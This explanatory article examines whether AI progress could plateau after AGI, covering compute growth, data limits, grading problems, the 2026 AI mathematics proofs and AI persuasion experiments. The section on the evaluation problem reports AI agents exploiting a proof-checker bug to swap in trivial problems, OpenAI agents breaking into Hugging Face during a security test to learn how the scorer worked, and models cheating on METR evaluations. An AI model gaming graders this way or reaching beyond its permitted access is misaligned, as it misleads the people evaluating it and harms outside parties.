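# Possible limits on AI capability after AGI

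## What would it mean for AI to plateau after AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people can. After such a system arrives, AI's lead over people could keep growing, grow more slowly, or stop growing for a while. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the best-known argument for continued growth to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself a mental skill. A machine that surpassed every person at mental work could therefore design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

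Anyone who expects a plateau after AGI thinks something would interrupt this sequence, or prevent it from starting, within about the first ten years. Identifying the cause is easier after defining AGI and specifying exactly what would stop.

### What counts as AGI

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single person, meaning it matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually every task people care about. A program that excels in only one field, like AlphaGo at the board game Go, does not qualify as ASI.

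To show the size of the step, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is fixed at 2010 because people get more done with better tools, which makes "better than people" a moving target. With good enough tools, the experts could even build an ASI and let it solve the problem, which they could not do with 2010 tools.

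There is a wide range of capability between AGI and ASI. A system that matched specialists in every field but beat none of them would be well past AGI and still short of ASI. Progress could stall there, just above the median person, or just below ASI, and in each case AI would have plateaued after AGI.

Other definitions set a different threshold for AGI, which changes what counts as a plateau after it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reserves the term for systems that perform at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. By that standard, a stall at the level of the median person would be a failure to reach AGI. The online essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* gives an economic definition, under which AGI is AI that can cost-effectively replace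 people at more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. A system that could do any job, but only for more than a human wage, would be AGI under the DeepMind definition but not under this one. A shortage of computing that would delay AGI under the economic definition could therefore appear as a plateau after AGI under DeepMind's.

AI abilities have also been less even so far than "human level" suggests, and in late 2026 they were extremely uneven. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent feats, a proof that solutions to a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down, a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. The evidence for most of these comes from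 the developers' own papers and announcements, and the runs were expensive. Genewein and colleagues count continual learning (picking up new skills during use), tasks with very long inputs and robust planning among the clear weaknesses of current models, and they report fairly broad agreement that the present training recipe is insufficient for AGI. The first AGI will therefore arrive when the weakest abilities reach human level, and by then the strongest will be far above it. A plateau "at human level" could only mean that the weakest abilities stop improving there.

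### Which lead would stop growing

An AI can be ahead of people in several ways at once. It can think better, finding ideas or errors that no person would. It can also think faster and hold more in memory. There can be many copies of it, each a running instance of the same trained model. The other copies can also have whatever one copy has learned, because a program's memory can be copied exactly, unlike a surgeon's thirty years of practice.

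Genewein and colleagues argue that the advantages of being digital (speed, memory, copying and the sharing of experience) all grow with computing power. Current models can already take in several books within seconds, and identical copies can pool the small adjustments that training makes to a model. But a record of what another agent did is sometimes not enough to learn how to act, so agents may learn less from shared experience than its volume suggests.

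AI could gain one of these advantages without the others. Chalmers stipulates that a machine does not become more intelligent just by running faster. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without a speed explosion, and vice versa. In a speed explosion, AI designers produce faster processors, which make the designers faster, and so on. Chalmers also mentions a population explosion, a rapid increase in the number of AI researchers.

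AI could plateau in the quality of its thinking while its speed and the number of copies kept growing. If developers ran out of ways to improve models' thinking once it reached about the level of a competent professional, but chip factories kept working, there would be more copies on faster chips every year. A company could then put ten thousand of them on a job that now occupies ten people. Quality could also keep improving while the number of copies stayed small, if better models needed so much computation that their owners could run only a few.

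Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, but their judgment is about collectives of AI systems. They leave open that individual systems might stall at that level. Two writers may therefore disagree about whether AI will plateau while agreeing on the facts, if one is writing about individual systems and the other about collectives.

A plateau is a period of years in which a stated AI advantage over people stops growing. If the advantage keeps growing at a lower rate, that is a slowdown. A forecaster has to name the advantage, the level at which it stops growing and how long it stays there. Without these details, a forecast such as "AI will plateau" could hardly turn out false. A testable forecast would be "From the second year after AGI to the tenth, no model gets better than a good specialist at designing experiments." The measure also has to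 track something people would recognise as greater ability, since a forecaster could otherwise produce a plateau by rescaling the measure. Chalmers notes that if intelligence explodes on one measure, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not.

### Training, inference and effective compute

Most of these advantages depend on computing power, or "compute". Developers use training compute to build a model and inference compute to run it afterwards. They can use extra inference compute to run more copies of the model or to run copies faster. They can also let the model deliberate longer on each task, which tends to improve its answers. This is called inference scaling. A developer with enough chips to build an AGI could presumably run many copies on the same chips, though estimates of how many differ widely.

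Counting chips understates the growth in effective compute, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by these gains in algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that needs a third of the operations triples effective compute, just as tripling the number of chips would.

Genewein and colleagues build their growth estimate from three factors:

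- Better hardware has raised the computation that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year, for six decades.
- Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade.
- Algorithms have become about 3 times more efficient each year. The yardstick here is how much computation it takes to match a fixed result, such as the score that the image-recognition program AlexNet achieved in 2012.

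The first two factors, 1.5 and 2.5, multiply to 3.75, which is close to the fourfold yearly growth in computation for the largest training runs. Including the third factor, 3, gives 11.25, which the researchers round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10<sup>10</sup>. Computers could then run ten billion copies of a present-day model for each copy they can run now, which is more copies than there are people.

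A small error in the yearly figure compounds into a large one over ten years. Rounding 11.25 down to 10 lowers the ten-year total by a factor of about three. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic progress is 6 times a year instead of 3. Using that estimate would double the yearly figure and multiply the ten-year total by 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand. If investment stops growing, the two remaining factors give 4.5 a year, which they round down to 4, and the total falls to about a million. They warn that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller.

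MacAskill and Moorhouse also put current growth in effective training compute at more than tenfold a year, but they do not expect it to last. In their moderate scenario, the largest training runs grow another 10,000-fold over the decade before electricity and other limits stop the growth, while algorithms become about 1,000 times more efficient. Together, these increase effective training compute ten-million-fold, or about 5 times a year. The ten-year increase is a thousandth of the DeepMind total. Their paper also gives a ten-year average of just over 10 times a year, but that figure is not comparable with DeepMind's because it includes growth in inference compute to measure total AI research effort. They also see roughly even odds that AI could speed up its own progress by improving its software on the same chips, which would add another factor of about a million.

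Even if AI stopped getting smarter, some of its advantages would keep growing under quite pessimistic assumptions, because it would become much cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues work through a case in which the job stays fixed, investment adds nothing, and only better chips and more efficient algorithms lower the cost. The cost of computing still falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would take about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

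It is much less certain how much the growth in effective compute would increase ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the computation of the step before, tenfold yearly growth gives steady progress and no explosion. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues treat both as possible, along with anything in between.

### What could stop the growth

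Chalmers identified where the argument for an intelligence explosion could fail. He distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average person), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent person) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse). Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires an ability for which each increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to build systems with that ability.

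Structural obstacles arise if no such ability exists. Human intelligence might already be near an upper limit, though Chalmers finds this implausible because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit recently. People might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves. Returns might also diminish. If a 10% improvement leads to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, no system will ever be more than about 21% better than the starting point. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubts that they would set in so fast. He argues that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance.

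Correlation obstacles could arise if an ability such as programming amplified itself without improving other abilities much. AI might then become far better at writing software but no better at science or diplomacy.

Manifestation obstacles are cases where the capacity to build better systems exists but nobody uses it. Some are situational, such as a disaster or a lack of resources. Others are motivational: people, or the AI systems themselves, might not want more capable successors, or might actively prevent them. Chalmers thought motivational obstacles were the most likely to stop an intelligence explosion, though he doubted that prevention would last indefinitely. David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects at an earlier step, arguing that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that Chalmers's defence does not make them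 plausible.

Chalmers let "soon after" mean "within decades", so an obstacle that delayed AI++ by fifteen years would be consistent with his argument but would still mean a plateau throughout the ten-year window after AGI.

Forecasters interested in the first years after AGI have drawn up a more concrete list of events that might keep the first generation in place:

- Plateau, in the narrower sense of a technical ceiling. Current methods might give out near human level, or the ceiling might be fundamental. A variant is a product that is 90 or 95% general and lacks only the skill at frontier research that it would need to improve itself.
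- Pause. Governments might halt development, perhaps by treaty. Human-level systems would alarm politicians whom weaker ones had left unmoved.
- Collapse. A war over Taiwan could wreck the supply of advanced chips and leave AI companies with the hardware they already had.
- Abstention. Developers might hold back because of their own safety policies.
- Windup. The next training run might cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take many months, after a long wait for experiments.

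Windup seems the least likely to cause a plateau, because it only delays each new model. The other four could plausibly last for years.

The obstacles on this list and Chalmers's fall into three groups. The first consists of limits on ability near the human level. It includes Chalmers's structural and correlation obstacles, the technical plateau, and most of the bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues discuss, such as a shortage of good training data and the difficulty of grading work that no person can do. They do not claim to know which of these would stop progress for years and which would only slow it.

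The second group of possible limits is shortages of the computing needed to run such systems, caused either by collapse or by demand outgrowing supply. Chalmers expected foreseeable energy resources to suffice for many generations of AI+. Fifteen years later, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected training runs to reach power limits within a decade.

The third is refusal. People may pause AI development, abstain from it, or more broadly be unwilling to supply the money, labour, land and permission that AI growth needs. Genewein and colleagues include deliberate slowdown among their bottlenecks, but note that economic and international rivalry might override it.

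These limits would hold back different advantages. A ceiling on ability would stop the quality of thought from improving, but the number of copies could still grow. A shortage of computing power would first limit the number of copies. The effect of refusal would depend on what people refused. If a government banned training new models but let companies keep running old ones, quality would stop improving while the number of copies grew.

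## Can AI that learns from people become better than people?

The case against a ceiling on ability near the human level is short.

### Why the human level looks arbitrary

People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, and they tire after a few hours. Someone with twice the working memory who thought ten times as fast would presumably be a better scientist than anyone alive, and no known law of nature rules out such a mind. Evolution rewarded surviving children rather than intelligence as such, so the pressure for more intelligence may have eased once our ancestors could dominate their surroundings. Engineers, by contrast, select AI systems directly for mental ability. Chalmers doubted that evolution had just reached an upper limit on intelligence, and the same doubt applies to AI, since it would be a coincidence if its limit were exactly the human level.

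The best reply accepts all of this but points out that people teach and grade AI. If Martians far cleverer than us built AI, they would train it on Martian writing, set it Martian problems and grade its answers themselves. As the AI approached the Martians' own level, useful examples would run short and the grading would become unreliable. Progress might then slow at the Martian level, even though that level has no wider significance. For the same reason, a slowdown near the human level on Earth would not be a coincidence.

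This argument gives reason to expect a slowdown only in the parts of training that depend on people. Current systems depend on people for text, concepts and scores, and each dependence has led to a separate argument that AI capability has a ceiling.

### The data wall

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of human writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly after each wrong guess. Bigger models need more text to make full use of their size, and Genewein and colleagues point out that models are growing faster than the world's supply of new text worth learning from. They cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Training on video, images and sound would delay this, but people produce those at a limited rate too.

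Models can write any amount of new training text, but training on it can make later models worse. A model learns only an approximation of its training text, so its output contains fewer unusual facts and phrasings than the original and presents some mistakes as facts. A model trained on that output learns a slightly narrower and less accurate picture, and its own output is narrower again. After several rounds, much of the rare material is gone. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naively recycling output in this way makes performance level off and even degenerate.

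Naive recycling trains a model on unsorted output. Suppose instead that the model makes a hundred attempts at each problem and the developer keeps only the ones that succeed. Training on these teaches the model to do in one try what used to take many, and it can then make a hundred attempts at harder problems. Several published methods have used AI output successfully after similar filtering. Genewein and colleagues think that the computation spent on answering millions or billions of users could yield a lot of material just beyond a model's current ability. All of this depends on being able to tell which attempts succeeded.

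Another answer is that people learn from far less data than models do. *But won’t we run out of data*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that this proves it is possible to learn from much less data, so a shortage would hold developers up only until they invented better methods. That possibility is hard to dispute, but the argument doesn't establish when developers would find those methods. A child's brain starts with structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape, so its ability to learn from little data may be difficult to copy, and a delay of five or ten years would be enough for a plateau.

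Running out of text would not stop AI at the human level in particular, though. A large collection of human writing contains more than any one person knows. It also records things its authors could not have predicted, such as the results of their experiments. A model that learned to predict those results would be better at predicting them than the people who wrote them down.

### Learning without human examples

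The clearest evidence that a system can do without human examples comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, trained without human games, starting from the rules and random moves. A neural network proposed promising moves, and a search looked ahead from them and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to propose the moves the search had found, which made the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

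For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. In Go, at least, imitating people had held the programs back. AlphaZero then used much the same method to overtake the strongest existing programs in chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are exact, a computer can play an enormous number of games, and every game ends with an undisputed winner. Developers can come close to these conditions in any field that has a good simulator. Genewein and colleagues describe a DeepMind agent that trained on a very large set of automatically generated tasks, many of them involving other agents, and note that the amount of simulated practice can grow with computing power. Language models now also get much of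 their training through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts towards whatever earned a higher score. The training stages that rely on it have started to overtake text prediction as the largest use of computation.

A simulator contains only what its makers understood well enough to program. According to Genewein and colleagues, nobody can simulate new organisms, or weather over longer periods, precisely enough. An agent trained in a faulty simulator also learns to exploit the faults. Researchers have begun using language models to simulate groups of people, which might help with subjects such as negotiation. But those models learned from human text, so this approach still depends on people.

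### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the report with Genewein, argues that models trained mainly on the products of human thought can absorb and recombine the concepts in them but cannot form new ones. People formed concepts such as force by dealing with the physical world, then recorded them in the words and symbols that models learn from. Lerchner thinks computation alone cannot form concepts this way, because only an agent with experiences can map physical reality to symbols and back. If he is right, a single AI system might beat people in speed and memory without ever going beyond their concepts.

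Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the same amount of text, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model, lacking calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. On this view, the rapid recent gains on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) come from mastering what people already know, and progress beyond that would be slower.

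In the thought experiment, a model limited to the books of 1650 would lack both the measurements and the concepts behind general relativity, so if it failed to derive the theory, we would not know which of the two it had needed. Nobody in 1650 could have derived general relativity from those books either. People needed more than two further centuries, a great deal of new mathematics and a long series of new measurements. A fairer test would also give the model instruments and time to use them.

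Lerchner's underlying argument also began as an argument about consciousness. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, summarises it as the claim that some philosophers of mind confuse physical processes with abstract descriptions of them, and that symbolic computation alone cannot produce consciousness. Bishop finds earlier versions of the claim in John Searle and several others, and thinks it survives newer theories that treat computation as something a physical mechanism does. Someone who accepts all of this can still doubt the barrier, because a new concept proves useful by improving predictions, and an observer can check those predictions without knowing whether the system experiences anything. AlphaGo Zero found strategies that experts had not considered, presumably without any conscious experience of Go. Lerchner could answer that Go positions already come as symbols, so AlphaGo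 Zero never had to take the hard step from raw sensation to symbols.

A more modest version of the barrier doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. New concepts have to be tested against the world, and experiments take time. Chemical reactions and the movement of heavy objects don't speed up because a faster mind planned the experiment. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck, and expect that it could hold the growth of intelligence to the pace of empirical science. Such a bottleneck would slow AI progress without limiting how capable AI could eventually become.

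### The evaluation problem

Even without human examples, training still needs a way to score answers. A system produces several answers, a grader ranks them, and training makes answers like the higher-ranked ones more likely. This works well while the grader can see what is wrong with a bad answer. Near the limit of the grader's understanding, a good answer and a slightly better one get the same score, so the system learns nothing from the difference. Beyond that limit, a wrong answer that sounds right can outscore a right answer that the grader cannot follow, and training then makes the answers more convincing.

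Human graders are also slow. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems are exhausting new benchmarks faster and faster, and that once AI performance is superhuman, people could no longer grade the work, or at least not fast enough. They consider an evaluation crisis a serious possibility and one of the most likely practical obstacles to AI improving itself.

However, judging is often easier than doing. A patient can tell that a treatment worked without being able to invent it. When the outcome is clear, human graders can train a system to perform well beyond human ability. When the outcome is hard to judge, developers can try to break the task into smaller parts that a weaker grader can judge, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. This helps only with tasks that can be divided this way, and it is unclear how many important ones can be.

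AI can also grade AI, which solves the problem of speed. Two systems can compete in a game that one of them must lose, or one system can set problems for another. But automated graders have bugs and may share the blind spots of the systems they grade. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Other agents quickly began using the trick on problems they had failed to solve. Some agents then warned the others unprompted, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these whistleblowers could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it. Genewein and colleagues add that AI referees would also have to withstand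 collusion and persuasion.

Something similar has happened outside a staged setting. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

Cheating also makes it harder to tell whether progress has stopped. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR got three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. An apparent plateau or leap in such numbers would mostly reflect the scoring rule.

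Mathematics has a much better grader. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows. Checking takes no insight, so the program can grade work that no person could. The check doesn't show whether a theorem matters, and it verifies only the exact statement in the file, so someone has to make sure that statement is the one people care about.

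### The 2026 mathematics results

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed within a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of text), and that another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

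In this proof, an outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion. The prize rules allow such a force, but the case without one stayed open, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. The Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", but it considers a solution for the prize only after the solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

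Whether the agents worked independently is disputed. OpenAI started the run after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem. Even a rumour helps somewhat, because it suggests that such a problem can be solved. Buckmaster has since questioned whether OpenAI's system drew on drafts that the pair had kept in the company's coding tool, which OpenAI denies.

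A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper. For example, one estimate in the written paper needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is proved by a different argument. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they deny that the code verifies the written proof. In a simpler test, they asked a chatbot for a Lean version of a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof they gave it had the wrong factors, and the chatbot replaced them with the right ones without mentioning the change.

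They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, as a faithful translation must, is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers the worst case over all possible texts, so it is weak evidence of how hard one particular paper is to translate. The practical harm is that people learn from the text, which Lean does not check. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

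In early October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts at once, covering hundreds of problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the release included advances related to three of the remaining Millennium problems, and that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich thought the one on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. The Next Web reported that month that OpenAI had warned that the others could contain errors, and people have to check those. At a meeting in London at the end of October, mathematicians complained that the labs' papers were almost impenetrable.

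Checking has gone further for two later results. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. Five outside physicists confirmed on 10 November that the Lean version, about a million lines long, states the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem statement, told Mint that the proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. He thought people would have finished it by the 1990s if there had been ten researchers like Balaban.

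On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it within a day, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. A second paper from the same day, by Buckmaster and Alpöge, claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. It relied on a data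 file they had not yet released, so nobody else could check it fully.

These results are strong evidence that AI is not generally limited to the level of its graders. A checker with no understanding of mathematics certified a proof that nobody has read in full, on a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 160 years. No human text contained the proof, so the data wall did not prevent this result either.

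These results are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier. People had already stated every one of these problems precisely enough to write in code. Witten's remark suggests that the Yang–Mills proof needed more work along a known route, which many copies of a model can do. In the Riemann case Alpöge chose the approach, though he says that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he does not yet fully understand the argument and expects most of it to prove unnecessary. The barrier will look much less plausible if mathematicians find a new concept in those 17 million lines, but Lerchner's hypothesis will have survived a hard test if they find only a recombination of known techniques.

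### Fields without a proof checker

Few subjects have anything like Lean, the automatic proof checker. Software comes closest, because a program can be run against tests and an attack on a computer either succeeds or fails. Automatic checking probably helps explain why AI has made its most striking gains in mathematics and code. But software tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and a badly designed program can pass them all.

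In medicine and materials science, experiments ultimately determine which ideas work, and they can be slow. AI systems can already propose new uses for existing drugs and rank them within hours, but only trials in patients can show which ones work, and a trial can take years. Because the results don't depend on human judgment, human ability does not cap how good AI can become in these fields. If an AI's judgment about which experiments to run is better than ours, it learns more from each one, and its lead keeps growing at the pace of the experiments.

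The argument that human teachers limit AI is most convincing for work that only people can judge, such as a legal strategy, a reform of a school system or a theory of history. The results of such work may take decades to appear and be hard to separate from the effects of other events. Training then has to rely on graders' opinions of the work, so the system learns to satisfy the graders. In these areas, AI could well reach the level of a good professional and then stay near it for years.

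Skills learned in fields where answers can be checked might carry over to other fields. A model that has learned from a million proofs to notice its errors and abandon a failing approach could use those habits on a legal brief. The evidence so far is mixed. The generation of models that settles famous conjectures is still weak at robust planning, so the transfer is at best incomplete. Genewein and colleagues report that several old weaknesses, including invented facts, have eased with each generation, but developers were working directly on those weaknesses, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to training on mathematics.

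## On which tasks does greater intelligence stop helping?

A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence could only draw with her. The data wall and the other limits discussed so far concern how good a mind people can train. This limit comes from the rules of the game, so it applies to any player, however that player learned.

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom because people can already play it perfectly. Multiplying twenty-digit numbers in one's head has a lot, as shown by the fact that a pocket calculator beats everyone at it. An AI's lead over the best humans at a task can't exceed the headroom. If most tasks that matter had little headroom, AI would plateau soon after AGI even if nothing had gone wrong with its training.

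For most tasks, nobody knows what the best possible performance would be. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no other agent can beat on a weighted average of all the tasks a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, and the theory gives no estimate of how far below it people are on any particular task.

### Chess and Go

The benefit of greater intelligence is easier to measure in games. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any human, 2882, in 2014. The strongest programs are rated above 3,600, though the comparison is rough because computers and humans are rated on separate lists. On chess's Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>) of the available points, which is about 98% for a 700-point lead. The programs therefore have almost nothing left to gain against human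 champions, even if they keep improving.

It is harder to establish how far the best chess programs are from perfect play. Computers have worked out the correct result for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts, a simpler game, ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, but nobody has a similar proof for chess. When two top programs start from the normal opening position, they draw nearly every game, so tournament organisers start them from lopsided positions to get some wins. If chess is a draw, as most experts believe, the best programs could probably draw against a perfect opponent most of the time.

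In Go, people also fall well short of the best possible play. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, one of the world's strongest players, after giving him a two-stone head start, which is large at that level. But Go programs still have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by surrounding its stones in a pattern that it misjudged. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to look for one.

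### Medical diagnosis

Doctors seem to have a lot of room to improve on hard cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into puzzles in which the solver asks questions and orders tests one at a time. The paper's AI system diagnosed up to 85.5% of cases correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the doctors worked without colleagues or search engines and the journal chooses cases that are baffling. Most of an ordinary doctor's patients have common illnesses, which leave less room for improvement.

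Even a perfect diagnostician would make mistakes. Suppose that 80% of patients with a certain set of symptoms and test results have disease A and the other 20% have disease B. The best diagnosis is always A, and it is wrong for one patient in five. Statisticians call this irreducible error. Thinking harder about the same information would not remove it, but a new blood test that distinguished the two diseases would, and greater intelligence might help someone invent that test.

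### The claim about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by Knight Columbia, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use irreducible error to argue that AI will rarely leave people far behind. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread over decades. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argue that speed matters little in most work and that people with good tools are already close to the limit in many areas. They consider chess an exception because people calculate slowly, which is a disadvantage in the game.

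"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. It predicts the same for persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that evolution never rewarded our ancestors for winning forecasting contests, so there is no particular reason to think humans reached the ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their claim was not about biology. They argued that people forecast as well as they do because of polls, statistics, training and computers, and that AI will improve those tools too, so human forecasters will also get better. Another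 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, already counts both predictions as falsified or soon to be. That judgment seems premature for both, for different reasons.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Several of the researchers work at Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a language model. They measured persuasion as the shift in agreement beyond that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

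| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research, and their choice of issues | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
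| AI, slowed to human pace | Instructions to persuade with information | About 10 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the top performers in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000. Board-game players have improved by studying the programs that beat them, so the debaters were allowed to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching added about one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 people who took the human role in the first two experiments did better than the average AI. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points.

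The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in effect, and the number of accurate claims explained less. The AI out-persuaded experts by presenting more material, a kind of advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor had thought would matter in few tasks outside games.

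The Oxford study does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. The fourth experiment came closest to testing that. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity by choice. Their published defence of the essay predates the Oxford study. Nobody knows whether an AI could talk someone out of their savings better than a skilled con artist, and no ethics board would approve an experiment to find out.

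The experiments also suggest where persuasion might reach a ceiling. The effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained about 4 points, so gaining another 4 might take more than 100 claims in total. At the AI's usual density, that would be nearly 6,000 words, or about 25 minutes of reading, while a typical chat lasts 14 minutes. A more intelligent system might find better claims instead of more of them, but producing claims faster would soon stop helping because people can only read so much in a chat.

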